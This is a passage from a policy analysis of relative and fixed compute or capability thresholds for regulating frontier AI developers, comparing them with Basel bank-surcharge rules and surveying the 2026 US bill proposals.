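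A law could end most of the guessing by making developers report their compute totals to a regulator, but keeping those totals confidential would be harder. If the regulator set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run and announced it as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, anyone could work out that some developer had completed a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the industry could probably guess which developer it was.

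A reference point based on compute could, in principle, easily include unreleased models, because a training run uses the same number of operations whether or not the developer sells the result. But these models would become known only if developers had to report them.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training, so lower is better. It captures improvements in method that a count of operations misses, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

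However, it misses everything reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, on which higher scores are better. 机器之心 gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that covered models with a loss below 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 and exempt o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, each had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

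Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the two companies' losses aren't comparable either, because each company uses its own test data. To rank models from different companies, a regulator would need a common text that none of them had used in training. The ranking could include unreleased models, but only the developers could run the test, since customers don't normally have access to a model as it was before post-training.

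### How a capability index is built

A regulator could instead measure what finished models can do and combine the results into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

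where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A statistical program estimates all three quantities together from the scores of many models on many benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they took mostly different tests.

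The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The next table applies the formula to two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML tests how well models handle unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles. The first two rows are Epoch AI's figures, and the other two extend the calculation to 174, the current record, and to a model five points higher.

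| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |
| 179 | 94% | 99.9% |

ARC-AGI separates models well around 145 but doesn't separate today's best model from a clearly better one. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. The best-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on it in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 percent in 2025. Understanding AI puts the maximum legitimate score at about 93 percent, because around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

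Epoch AI deals with saturation in the ECI by adding harder benchmarks while keeping the old ones, and its *Overview* counts 41 in all. But every addition changes the whole calculation. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* warns that a model's value may shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again. A company just inside a legal threshold could therefore fall outside it because someone had tested a competitor's model. To prevent this, a law would have to freeze the index on a given date or let models keep the status they had when first scored.

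The uncertainty is large compared with the differences between leading models. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a 90 percent interval of 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about 7 points, equivalent to half a year of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. In September, only 4 points separated the top three models, with GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

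Which model leads also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra was first overall and set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. Highly specialised models can score low overall even if they are excellent in their own field. A threshold based on the ECI could therefore fail to cover a model designed for biology, just as the export rule's aggregate of benchmarks could have exempted one.

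A fixed gap in points can also represent a different amount of time when the pace of progress changes. The best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. A model 14 points behind the leader is now about a year behind, but at the earlier rate it would have been nearly two years behind.

Most of the data behind the ECI comes from tests that outsiders can run on released models. That makes the index much easier to check than training compute, but it leaves out models that companies don't release. Scoring also takes time, since a model needs at least four usable benchmark results.

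### An index that changes version nine times in a year

Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index went through nine versions in 2026, as the company added harder tests, dropped old ones and changed how it graded answers.

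VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the leading models had become too good for the old tests, and that the first of these versions, in January 2026, lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. A law that covered every model scoring at least 60 would have covered the leaders in December 2025 and no models in January 2026. A law that covered every model within 10 points of the leader would still have applied to the leaders, but it could also have started to cover weaker models. If all scores shrank in proportion, a model 14 points behind the leader on the old scale would be within 10 points on the new one.

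Smaller changes to the index matter too. In August the company replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly although the models being tested were the same. In June it raised the weight of agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a long piece of work by itself, from 25 to 34 percent, and in October it returned to four equal categories. These decisions are reasonable for a company that advises customers on which model to buy, but if a law relied on the index, a private firm would be deciding who has legal duties each time it made such a change. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* records the date and version of every score because of these changes, and a regulator would have to do at least the same.

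The number of companies covered also depends heavily on how far behind the leader a model can be and still fall under the law. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the best score of each leading company in July: Anthropic 60, OpenAI 59, Moonshot AI 57, SpaceXAI 54, and Z AI and Meta 51 each. A rule covering models within 5 points of the leader would have applied to three of these companies, and one covering models within 10 points would have applied to all six. The difference between the two rules would probably have been smaller a few months earlier, because until June one or two companies had usually held the lead by themselves.

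### Testing by a public body

A public body could choose the tests and run them itself. It could also measure the harm that a law is meant to prevent, which general indices measure only indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes such a test for biological weapons. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

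Such a test is slower than an automated benchmark, and it measures how much a model helps an attacker regardless of what other models can do. To use it for a relative threshold, the public body would have to run it on the leading model and on every candidate, and repeat it whenever a new leader appeared.

The best evaluators are also struggling to keep up with new models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* raises a related problem for safety policies that rely on tests to show what a model can't do. If two models pass the hardest test available, the test can show that both are highly capable, but not which is ahead or by how much.

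A public body could test every company's models under the same conditions, which is a clear advantage over a company comparing itself with its rivals. Anthropic's AECI gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models with the best settings available internally and OpenAI's with public ones. The 3-point lead might shrink or disappear if both were tested under the same conditions. The scores also can't be checked against the ECI, because Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software but added many benchmarks of its own. It gives Fable 5.1 a score of 174.6, whereas Epoch AI gave it 164 in September.

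Measuring models under equal conditions requires access to them. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, independent testers who would have much the same access as employees and could examine unreleased models. A law could give a public body this access by right, and the body could also use it to check compute totals. It would have to work fast, because Anthropic alone had a new strongest internal model in August, September and November.

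Kaplan proposes combining several measures. Loss would give early warning, capability indices would measure finished models, and other tests would show whether a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This approach suits a company deciding whether to slow down, because the company can weigh conflicting evidence. A statute must give a yes or no answer for each model, so it would have to specify what happens when the measures disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

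### Three reference points, three sets of models

The choice of reference point can matter more than the exact distance from it. The table below compares three rules. The first covers models within a factor of ten of the largest published run. The second uses the largest run of any kind, including internal ones, assumed here to be 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That is Nesov's guess for a model whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed until January. The third covers models within 10 points of the best released model's capability score. The two unnamed Claude models are invented, but both fit McCandlish's description.

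| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest published run (threshold 5 × 10^25) | Largest internal run (threshold 1.5 × 10^26) | Best released score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10^26 (Nesov's guess) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Leading Claude model | 8 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Leading Claude model | 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

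Grok 4 sets the first threshold, but the third rule almost certainly doesn't cover it. It was roughly as capable as GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch AI's scale, 24 points below the record. Counting internal runs makes the compute rule worse at finding the leading released models, because one very large run for a model that nobody outside the developer can use raises the threshold for everyone.

Internal models have a similar effect on a rule based on capability. 机器之心 lists AECI scores for three unreleased Anthropic models, the latest of which is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. If a law covered every model within 5 points of the best one, whether or not the best one had been released, it would not cover Fable 5.2.

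| Model | AECI | Best released model as reference (174.4 or more) | Best internal model as reference (181.3 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic internal, November | 186.3 | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic internal, September | 181.8 | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | Covered | Not covered |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | Covered | Not covered |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 176.4 | Covered | Not covered |
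| Anthropic internal, August | 175.8 | Covered | Not covered |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | Covered | Not covered |
| Claude Fable 5 | 169.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The law covers seven of these eight models if the reference is the best released model. If the reference is the best internal model, the law covers only two, and nobody outside Anthropic can buy either of them, so every model that the public uses would be exempt. With a wider distance of 10 points, the law would also cover Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the last by a tenth of a point.

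A law can avoid this by measuring distance from the best released model while still imposing duties on unreleased ones. It then automatically covers any internal model that beats everything on the market, and that model doesn't push released models out of coverage. Companies can also use public test results to track the threshold without learning one another's secrets.

The regulator would still have to find out that a strong internal model exists and get it tested. Outsiders know that OpenAI had such a model in November because the company published its pretraining loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. But outsiders, including Anthropic, have no capability score for it.

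## How developers could respond to a relative trigger

Even if a regulator could measure the frontier perfectly, developers would react to the threshold it set. A developer can avoid duties under a fixed threshold only by using less compute, but under a relative threshold it can also avoid them if a competitor trains a larger model. No government has enforced a relative threshold on AI developers, and nobody knows how they would behave under one. But bank regulators have used relative scores for more than a decade, and several studies have measured how banks respond.

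### A follower that waits for the leader

Suppose a law uses a frontier-connected threshold of the kind Kumar and Manning describe. The threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date, and the law applies it to each model on the day of release. The largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A company called Beta plans a model of 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It believes that its larger rival, Alpha, is three months from finishing a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would raise the threshold to 1.5 × 10^26.

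Beta can release its model on time and spend $20 million on the tests and security that the law requires. It can instead train a model just below the threshold. At the earlier price of $275 million for 10^26 FLOP, this saves about $85 million in computing. If the weaker model brings in $110 million less, Beta loses about $25 million overall. Beta can also train the model as planned and delay its release by three months, losing $4 million in sales each month.

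| What Beta does | Cost if Alpha finishes on time | Cost if Alpha doesn't | Cost under a fixed threshold of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases on time and complies | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Trains a smaller model | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Waits three months | $12 million | $32 million | $32 million |

Under the fixed threshold, Beta complies, because waiting only adds to the bill. Under the relative threshold, its choice depends on how likely Alpha is to finish on time. If *p* is that probability, *C* the cost of the duties and *D* the cost of the delay, Beta gains by waiting when

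*p* × *C* > *D*.

Here that means a probability above 60 percent. If Beta waits and Alpha finishes, the public gets the same model three months later without the tests.

A company competing for first place would lose far more than $4 million a month by waiting, so it would rarely do so. Developers some distance behind the leader are more tempted to wait, and they are also the most likely to be near a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run.

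### What the leader controls

Alpha's new model is above the threshold whatever Beta does, but Beta's duties depend on whether Alpha reports its training run. If Alpha reports the run, Beta no longer has those duties. Alpha may prefer to keep the run secret, since the duties use up its rivals' money and time.

Yearly updates would make secrecy especially useful. If the regulator sets the threshold each January and Alpha reports a December run a few weeks late, the threshold stays for another year at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a thirtieth of the true record. The simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model then gives about 23 new covered models instead of 15. At $20 million per model, the late report would cost other developers roughly $150 million. The law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report large runs before starting them and penalizing late reports.

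Alpha might also want a higher threshold, because large developers usually sell smaller models too. If it plans to release four models between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, reporting its record run promptly saves it $80 million.

Nobody would train a model merely to raise the threshold, because lifting it above Beta's 8 × 10^25 FLOP would take a run of more than 8 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $2.2 billion. The leading developer could raise it much more cheaply by counting research runs it was doing anyway as part of its largest model's training. A regulator using a relative threshold would therefore have to check whether the leader reports too much compute, in addition to checking whether developers report too little, as it would under a fixed threshold.

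If the law measures the frontier by the capability of released models, the leading developer can move the threshold by choosing when to release its next model. It would have to weigh any advantage from holding the model back against the lost sales.

### Banks that shrink every December

The best evidence on such behaviour comes from the rules for global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, developed the method in 2011. It gives each large bank a score based on its share of worldwide activity:

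score = weighted average of (bank's activity / total activity of all banks in the sample) × 10,000.

The average covers a dozen or so indicators, such as total size, cross-border lending and derivatives. A bank with a score of 130, equivalent to an average share of 1.3 percent, joins the list and must hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets (its assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily). The requirement rises one step for every 100 points. Indicators that made up nearly 87 percent of the original score used only the figure at the end of the financial year.

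A bank that shrinks for a few days in December therefore lowers its own score and raises everyone else's. If other banks' cuts reduce the world total by 1 percent, the score of a bank that changes nothing rises from 129 to 130.3, and the bank joins the list. Naylor (2024) points out that such cuts by only a few banks can change the capital requirements of all banks.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, looked for these cuts in quarterly data on 166 EU banks from late 2014 to early 2020. Official scores exist only for year-end, so they estimated scores for the other quarters and compared them with the year-end scores. The average bank's score fell by about 5 points at year-end. Banks that report figures for the official assessment cut theirs by another 4 points, and banks on the global list by a further 12, for a total of about 20. Some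 scores fell by more than 70 points.

Without these cuts, up to 13 banks would have faced stricter requirements in at least one year, and three of them would have joined the list. The cuts lowered the 13 banks' capital requirements by about €31 billion. The count is uncertain because Garcia and colleagues had no quarterly figures for banks outside the EU. If those banks also shrink in December, the world total falls and European banks gain less from their own cuts. In an extreme scenario where the total falls by 15 percent in the fourth quarter, 11 banks still move to a lower category. When Garcia and colleagues estimated the year-end scores by the same method as the other scores, the number of banks fell to nine in the main scenario and five in the extreme one. But banks also shrink at the end of other quarters, which makes the December cuts look smaller than they are.

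Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank had already found a similar pattern with about half as many banks. According to Garcia and colleagues, the Behn study estimated a year-end fall of 3 points for reporting banks and another 8 points for those on the global list. A more recent Bundesbank study by Pliszka and Schlam used a worldwide sample. According to its abstract, quoted in himaginary's *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか?* (2025), banks on the list made year-end cuts roughly twice as large as those of other banks.

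These comparisons can't easily show that the rules caused the cuts. Banks on the list differ from other banks, some taxes and levies also depend on year-end balance sheets, and customers may want cash at that time of year. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) came closer to isolating the cause in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*. They used quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022 to compare behaviour before and after the extra capital requirements began to apply in 2016. They also compared banks near a threshold, which can substantially reduce their capital requirements by shrinking slightly, with banks further away.

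The two groups behaved much alike before 2016. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold made much larger year-end cuts in their over-the-counter derivatives, which are privately traded contracts. Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the total year-end fall in these contracts to the rules. That is €30 trillion in face value, or about 5 percent of the world total, even though these derivatives make up less than 7 percent of a bank's score. The evidence for repos, a form of short-term secured borrowing, was weaker.

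Banks that expected to be just below a threshold made the sharpest cuts. They seemed to want a safety margin because they couldn't know how other banks would change the total. Banks just above a threshold cut less. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expected supervisors, who can overrule the score, to move them back up.

AI developers can't exactly copy the December trick, in which a bank shrinks for a few days and grows again in January, because a developer can't reduce the compute it has already used to train a model. It can only choose when to release or report the model and how to count its compute. But a threshold tied to the largest run is in one way easier to manipulate than the Basel score, because a single developer can triple it. Basel adds up the activity of about 75 banks, so a bank with 5 percent of the total can move that total by at most 5 percent.

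In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed discouraging year-end cuts by using averages over the whole year, preferably of daily values. In October 2026, it published final amendments against window dressing and opened a consultation on the scoring method (Basel Committee, 2026).

### American scores that drift upward

The United States calculates two scores for each bank on the list and applies whichever gives the higher capital requirement. Method 1 follows Basel. Method 2 mostly multiplies the bank's own figures by fixed coefficients based on world totals for 2012 and 2013. The Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients in 2015 so that a bank's score would depend only on its own activity. A bank could then plan its capital without guessing what its competitors would do.

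But economic growth and inflation make almost every bank larger in dollars, and with fixed coefficients a bank's score rises even if its market share stays the same. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal published in March, reports that the combined method 2 scores of the eight American banks rose by 18 percent between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their method 1 scores fell by 3 percent. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six of the banks now face higher requirements at home than under the Basel method. A fixed compute threshold has the same weakness, and training runs grow far faster than bank balance sheets.

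The Federal Reserve proposes to divide most of the coefficients by 1.2 once, a cut of about 17 percent, and then adjust them every year for growth in the American economy. It would use a three-year average of gross domestic product (GDP), not adjusted for inflation, and would not raise the coefficients when that average falls. Unlike Basel's world total, GDP barely responds to what any one bank does.

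The choice of index and starting year has large effects. According to the trade-press article *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, the surcharge coefficients would have fallen by 39.4 percent by 2025 if the Federal Reserve had indexed them to GDP since 2015. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, from the Financial Services Forum, an industry group, calls for an adjustment for all growth since 2012, which it puts at 91 percent. That would cut the coefficients by about 48 percent. The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on indexing to consumer prices, which usually rise more slowly than GDP. Legislators who index a compute threshold should expect similar lobbying.

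On 1 December, Vice Chair Michelle Bowman said the Federal Reserve expected to finalise the rule shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The Fed is also preparing to adjust its fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Some have not changed in four decades.

Basel's relative system also depends on a fixed cutoff, since banks with exposures above €200 billion must take part in the yearly assessment. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, reports that raising the cutoff to €350 billion would reduce the number of additional reporting banks by 60 percent. A relative compute threshold would need a similar cutoff for reporting.

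### Followers that arrive later and more cheaply

A developer can stay below a relative threshold without manipulating it, by waiting until better methods let it reach the same capability with less compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this process. When training becomes more efficient, a developer can reach a given capability for less money (the access effect) or a higher capability for the same money (the performance effect). The company with the largest budget therefore reaches a dangerous capability first, and by the time a company with a moderate budget reaches it, the leader can train a considerably better model.

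This is an argument for watching the leader closely, because regulators then learn about a new danger before it spreads. But it also means that the danger spreads to developers that a relative threshold may exempt. If the threshold is the largest run divided by *k*, the largest run grows by a factor *g* each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *a*, then a capability that first appears in the largest run can be reached below the threshold after

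ln *k* / ln(*g* × *a*) years.

If the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, that compute grows fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a developer staying just below the threshold could match today's leading model in about ten months. If the threshold started at the same level and stayed fixed, this would take about 25 months. Followers may be faster in practice because they can also train on the leader's output.

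Open-weight models are the most worrying case, since nobody can recall them. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were only four months behind the best closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a strong recent example. The Chinese company Moonshot released it in October 2026 and made it available for download in November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, erasing about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33 percent.

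Whether a relative compute threshold would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on how much compute Moonshot used to train it. As a rough comparison, Magic's results imply that the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another leading Chinese open-weight model, took about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot used up to six times as much, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be below a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro across most of that range, but not if Moonshot used as little compute as DeepSeek.

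A relative threshold based on capability would do better at first. The one-year limit in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover a general-purpose model four months behind the leaders, but only for about eight more months of progress.

### Making the threshold harder to exploit

A slower reference point would reduce both the leader's power and the follower's reason to wait. Suppose the law uses the geometric mean of the largest run at the last three year-ends, and that run has been 5 × 10^26 FLOP throughout. When Alpha triples the record, the threshold rises only 1.44-fold at the next update, from 5 × 10^25 to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below Beta's model. Beta would have to wait for the second update, more than a year later, and lose over $48 million in sales to avoid $20 million of duties.

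The drawback of a slow reference is that it falls behind a fast-moving frontier. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the three-year mean is a fifth of the latest record, so a threshold at a tenth of the mean is a fiftieth of the record. The simplified formula then gives about 26 new models a year instead of 15. Legislators could compensate by setting the threshold at half the mean. But if the largest runs stopped growing, the threshold would gradually rise to half the record and cover only about five new models a year.

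The law could also tie its threshold to something that no AI developer controls, as the Federal Reserve plans to do with GDP. One candidate is the total computing power of AI chips sold, which has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would reach about 1.6 × 10^27 after three years. Beta would gain nothing by waiting for Alpha, and Alpha couldn't change the threshold by hiding a run.

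Another option is to make duties last once a developer has them. A leader could then no longer release its rivals from duties on existing models by training a larger one, and a dangerous model would stay under supervision as the frontier advanced. But lasting duties are more expensive, which gives developers more reason to avoid them. If they cost Beta $10 million a year for three years on top of the initial $20 million, complying costs $50 million. Training the smaller model still costs only $25 million, so Beta would probably do that. It would wait only if it were at least 74 percent sure that Alpha would finish on time.

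The Federal Reserve wants narrower score bands under method 2 so that a slight increase in a bank's score no longer causes a large jump in required capital. An AI law could likewise add duties gradually as training compute rises. A developer just above a threshold would then avoid few additional duties by using slightly less compute, although the rules would be more complicated. Regulators could also keep the power to designate a developer that seems to be avoiding a threshold, as bank supervisors can.

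A minimum fixed threshold for the most important duties would limit what developers could gain from any of these tactics. Some banks face a similar minimum because their national regulator sets its own capital requirement, and only the higher of the national and global requirements counts. Naylor and colleagues observed that banks whose national requirement was higher tended to make smaller year-end cuts. Garcia and colleagues found that banks on the global list behaved no differently from other reporting banks if their national requirement was at least as high as the global one. Suppose $15 million of Beta's $20 million in duties depended on a fixed threshold and only $5 million on the relative one. Waiting three months would then cost Beta $12 million and save it at most $5 million, even if it were certain that Alpha would finish. For an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the duties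 tied to the fixed threshold would have to include testing before release, since later duties can't recall downloaded copies.

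## The 2026 dispute in Washington over 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP

In 2026, Washington debated whether to set a fixed threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The main House bills used 10^26, which the Biden administration chose in 2023 and three states later adopted. Anthropic wanted 10^25, the EU's figure, but only for large companies. The public argument was mostly about this tenfold difference, but the bills differ at least as much in how they measure a developer's size and in who may change the figure later.

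### Two House bills at 10^26

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in early June. The draft defines a frontier model much as California does, as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California counts anyone who trains such a model as a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft also requires the developer and its affiliates to have had revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year. Those with revenue above $500 million are large frontier developers, as in the states.

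According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new frontier model. Only large frontier developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor.

Suppose a startup with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on its investors' money. Because of the $50 million condition, it would have no duties as a frontier developer under the draft. California's SB 53 requires it to report critical safety incidents, but the draft would for three years override state laws aimed specifically at model development. That probably includes SB 53, so the startup would lose its state duties.

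Obernolte and Trahan closed this gap in the bill they introduced on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. (The printed text gives the compute figure as "10✖26", which is literally 260 operations, but the sponsors obviously meant 10^26.) The bill then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

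- A large frontier developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Each higher tier carries every duty of the tiers below it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework and have an outside auditor check annually whether they follow it. For very large developers, a licensed organisation also assesses whether the framework is good enough.

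LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were working on a separate bill, which Semafor considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The senators hadn't released its text.

### A figure that can only go up

The June draft's definitions include no procedure for changing the 10^26 figure, and the sponsors' summary mentions none. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security may raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but may not lower any of them, and must consider at least every two years whether to raise them.

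This restriction fits badly with the standard the FRONTIER Act sets. The Under Secretary must choose thresholds that cover only the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, considering factors that include advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP when the bill passes will take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. The Under Secretary could find at the first review that models trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP had become dangerous, and would still have to ask Congress for a lower threshold.

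The FRONTIER Act's standard is also absolute. To raise the threshold, the Under Secretary would need evidence that models just above 10^26 FLOP no longer present catastrophic risk, such as tests that found them harmless. Growth in the largest training runs would not in itself be a reason to raise it, as it is in California, where the yearly review is meant to keep the law focused on the frontier. If officials applied the Act's standard strictly, the threshold might never change.

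If they applied it loosely, the threshold would move in large steps. Training runs that grow fivefold a year become 25 times larger between reviews two years apart, and about 2.2 times larger again in the 180 days that must pass before a new figure takes effect. But the bill makes leaving the regulated class easier than the EU's AI Act does. A new figure applies to all duties that arise after it takes effect, so a developer whose models had fallen below it would apparently owe no further yearly audits.

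One practical advantage of allowing only increases is that a company whose planned model falls below the threshold knows that no official can later bring it under the law by changing the number. The backers of SB 1047 offered startups a similar assurance by barring the agency from changing the bill's $100 million cost threshold.

### Anthropic's figure and its size test

Anthropic (2026) set out its own proposal in June, in a policy document called the Advanced AI Framework. It would cover a developer that meets two conditions:

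1. It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
2. It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities may make sense.

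On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. The draft therefore very probably keeps the framework's size condition.

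The bill seems less flexible than the framework. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and that with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Presumably, only Congress could lower the compute threshold too.

The table applies the three tests to five invented companies. Each company's revenue and spending stayed constant over the past three years, all its revenue came from AI, and all its spending counts as AI research and development.

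| Company | Largest model (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI spending | June House draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small startup | 2 × 10^25 | $60 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ambitious startup | 3 × 10^26 | $20 million | $400 million | Not covered | Large | Not covered |
| Laboratory without products | 3 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Not covered | Lowest tier | Covered |
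| Established company with efficient methods | 8 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $4 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Market leader | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Large | Very large | Covered |

Anthropic's compute threshold is ten times lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but its test exempts the ambitious startup, which the Act puts in its middle tier. Anthropic's test also covers two companies that the Act regulates lightly or not at all. One is the laboratory without products, which is covered because high spending is enough even without revenue. The other is the established company, which the Act treats differently because its largest model took less than 10^26 FLOP.

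A bill can cover more companies without being stricter overall. Safety advocates mostly criticized what Anthropic's draft would let the government do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would register with the department but need no licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Cimino later said it was probably time to re-evaluate the "thresholds", but he meant the amounts of harm required to block a model and did not offer to change the 10^25 figure.

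### Would 10^25 sweep in startups?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, attacked the figure the day after the leak. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he said 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models, and that rich laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

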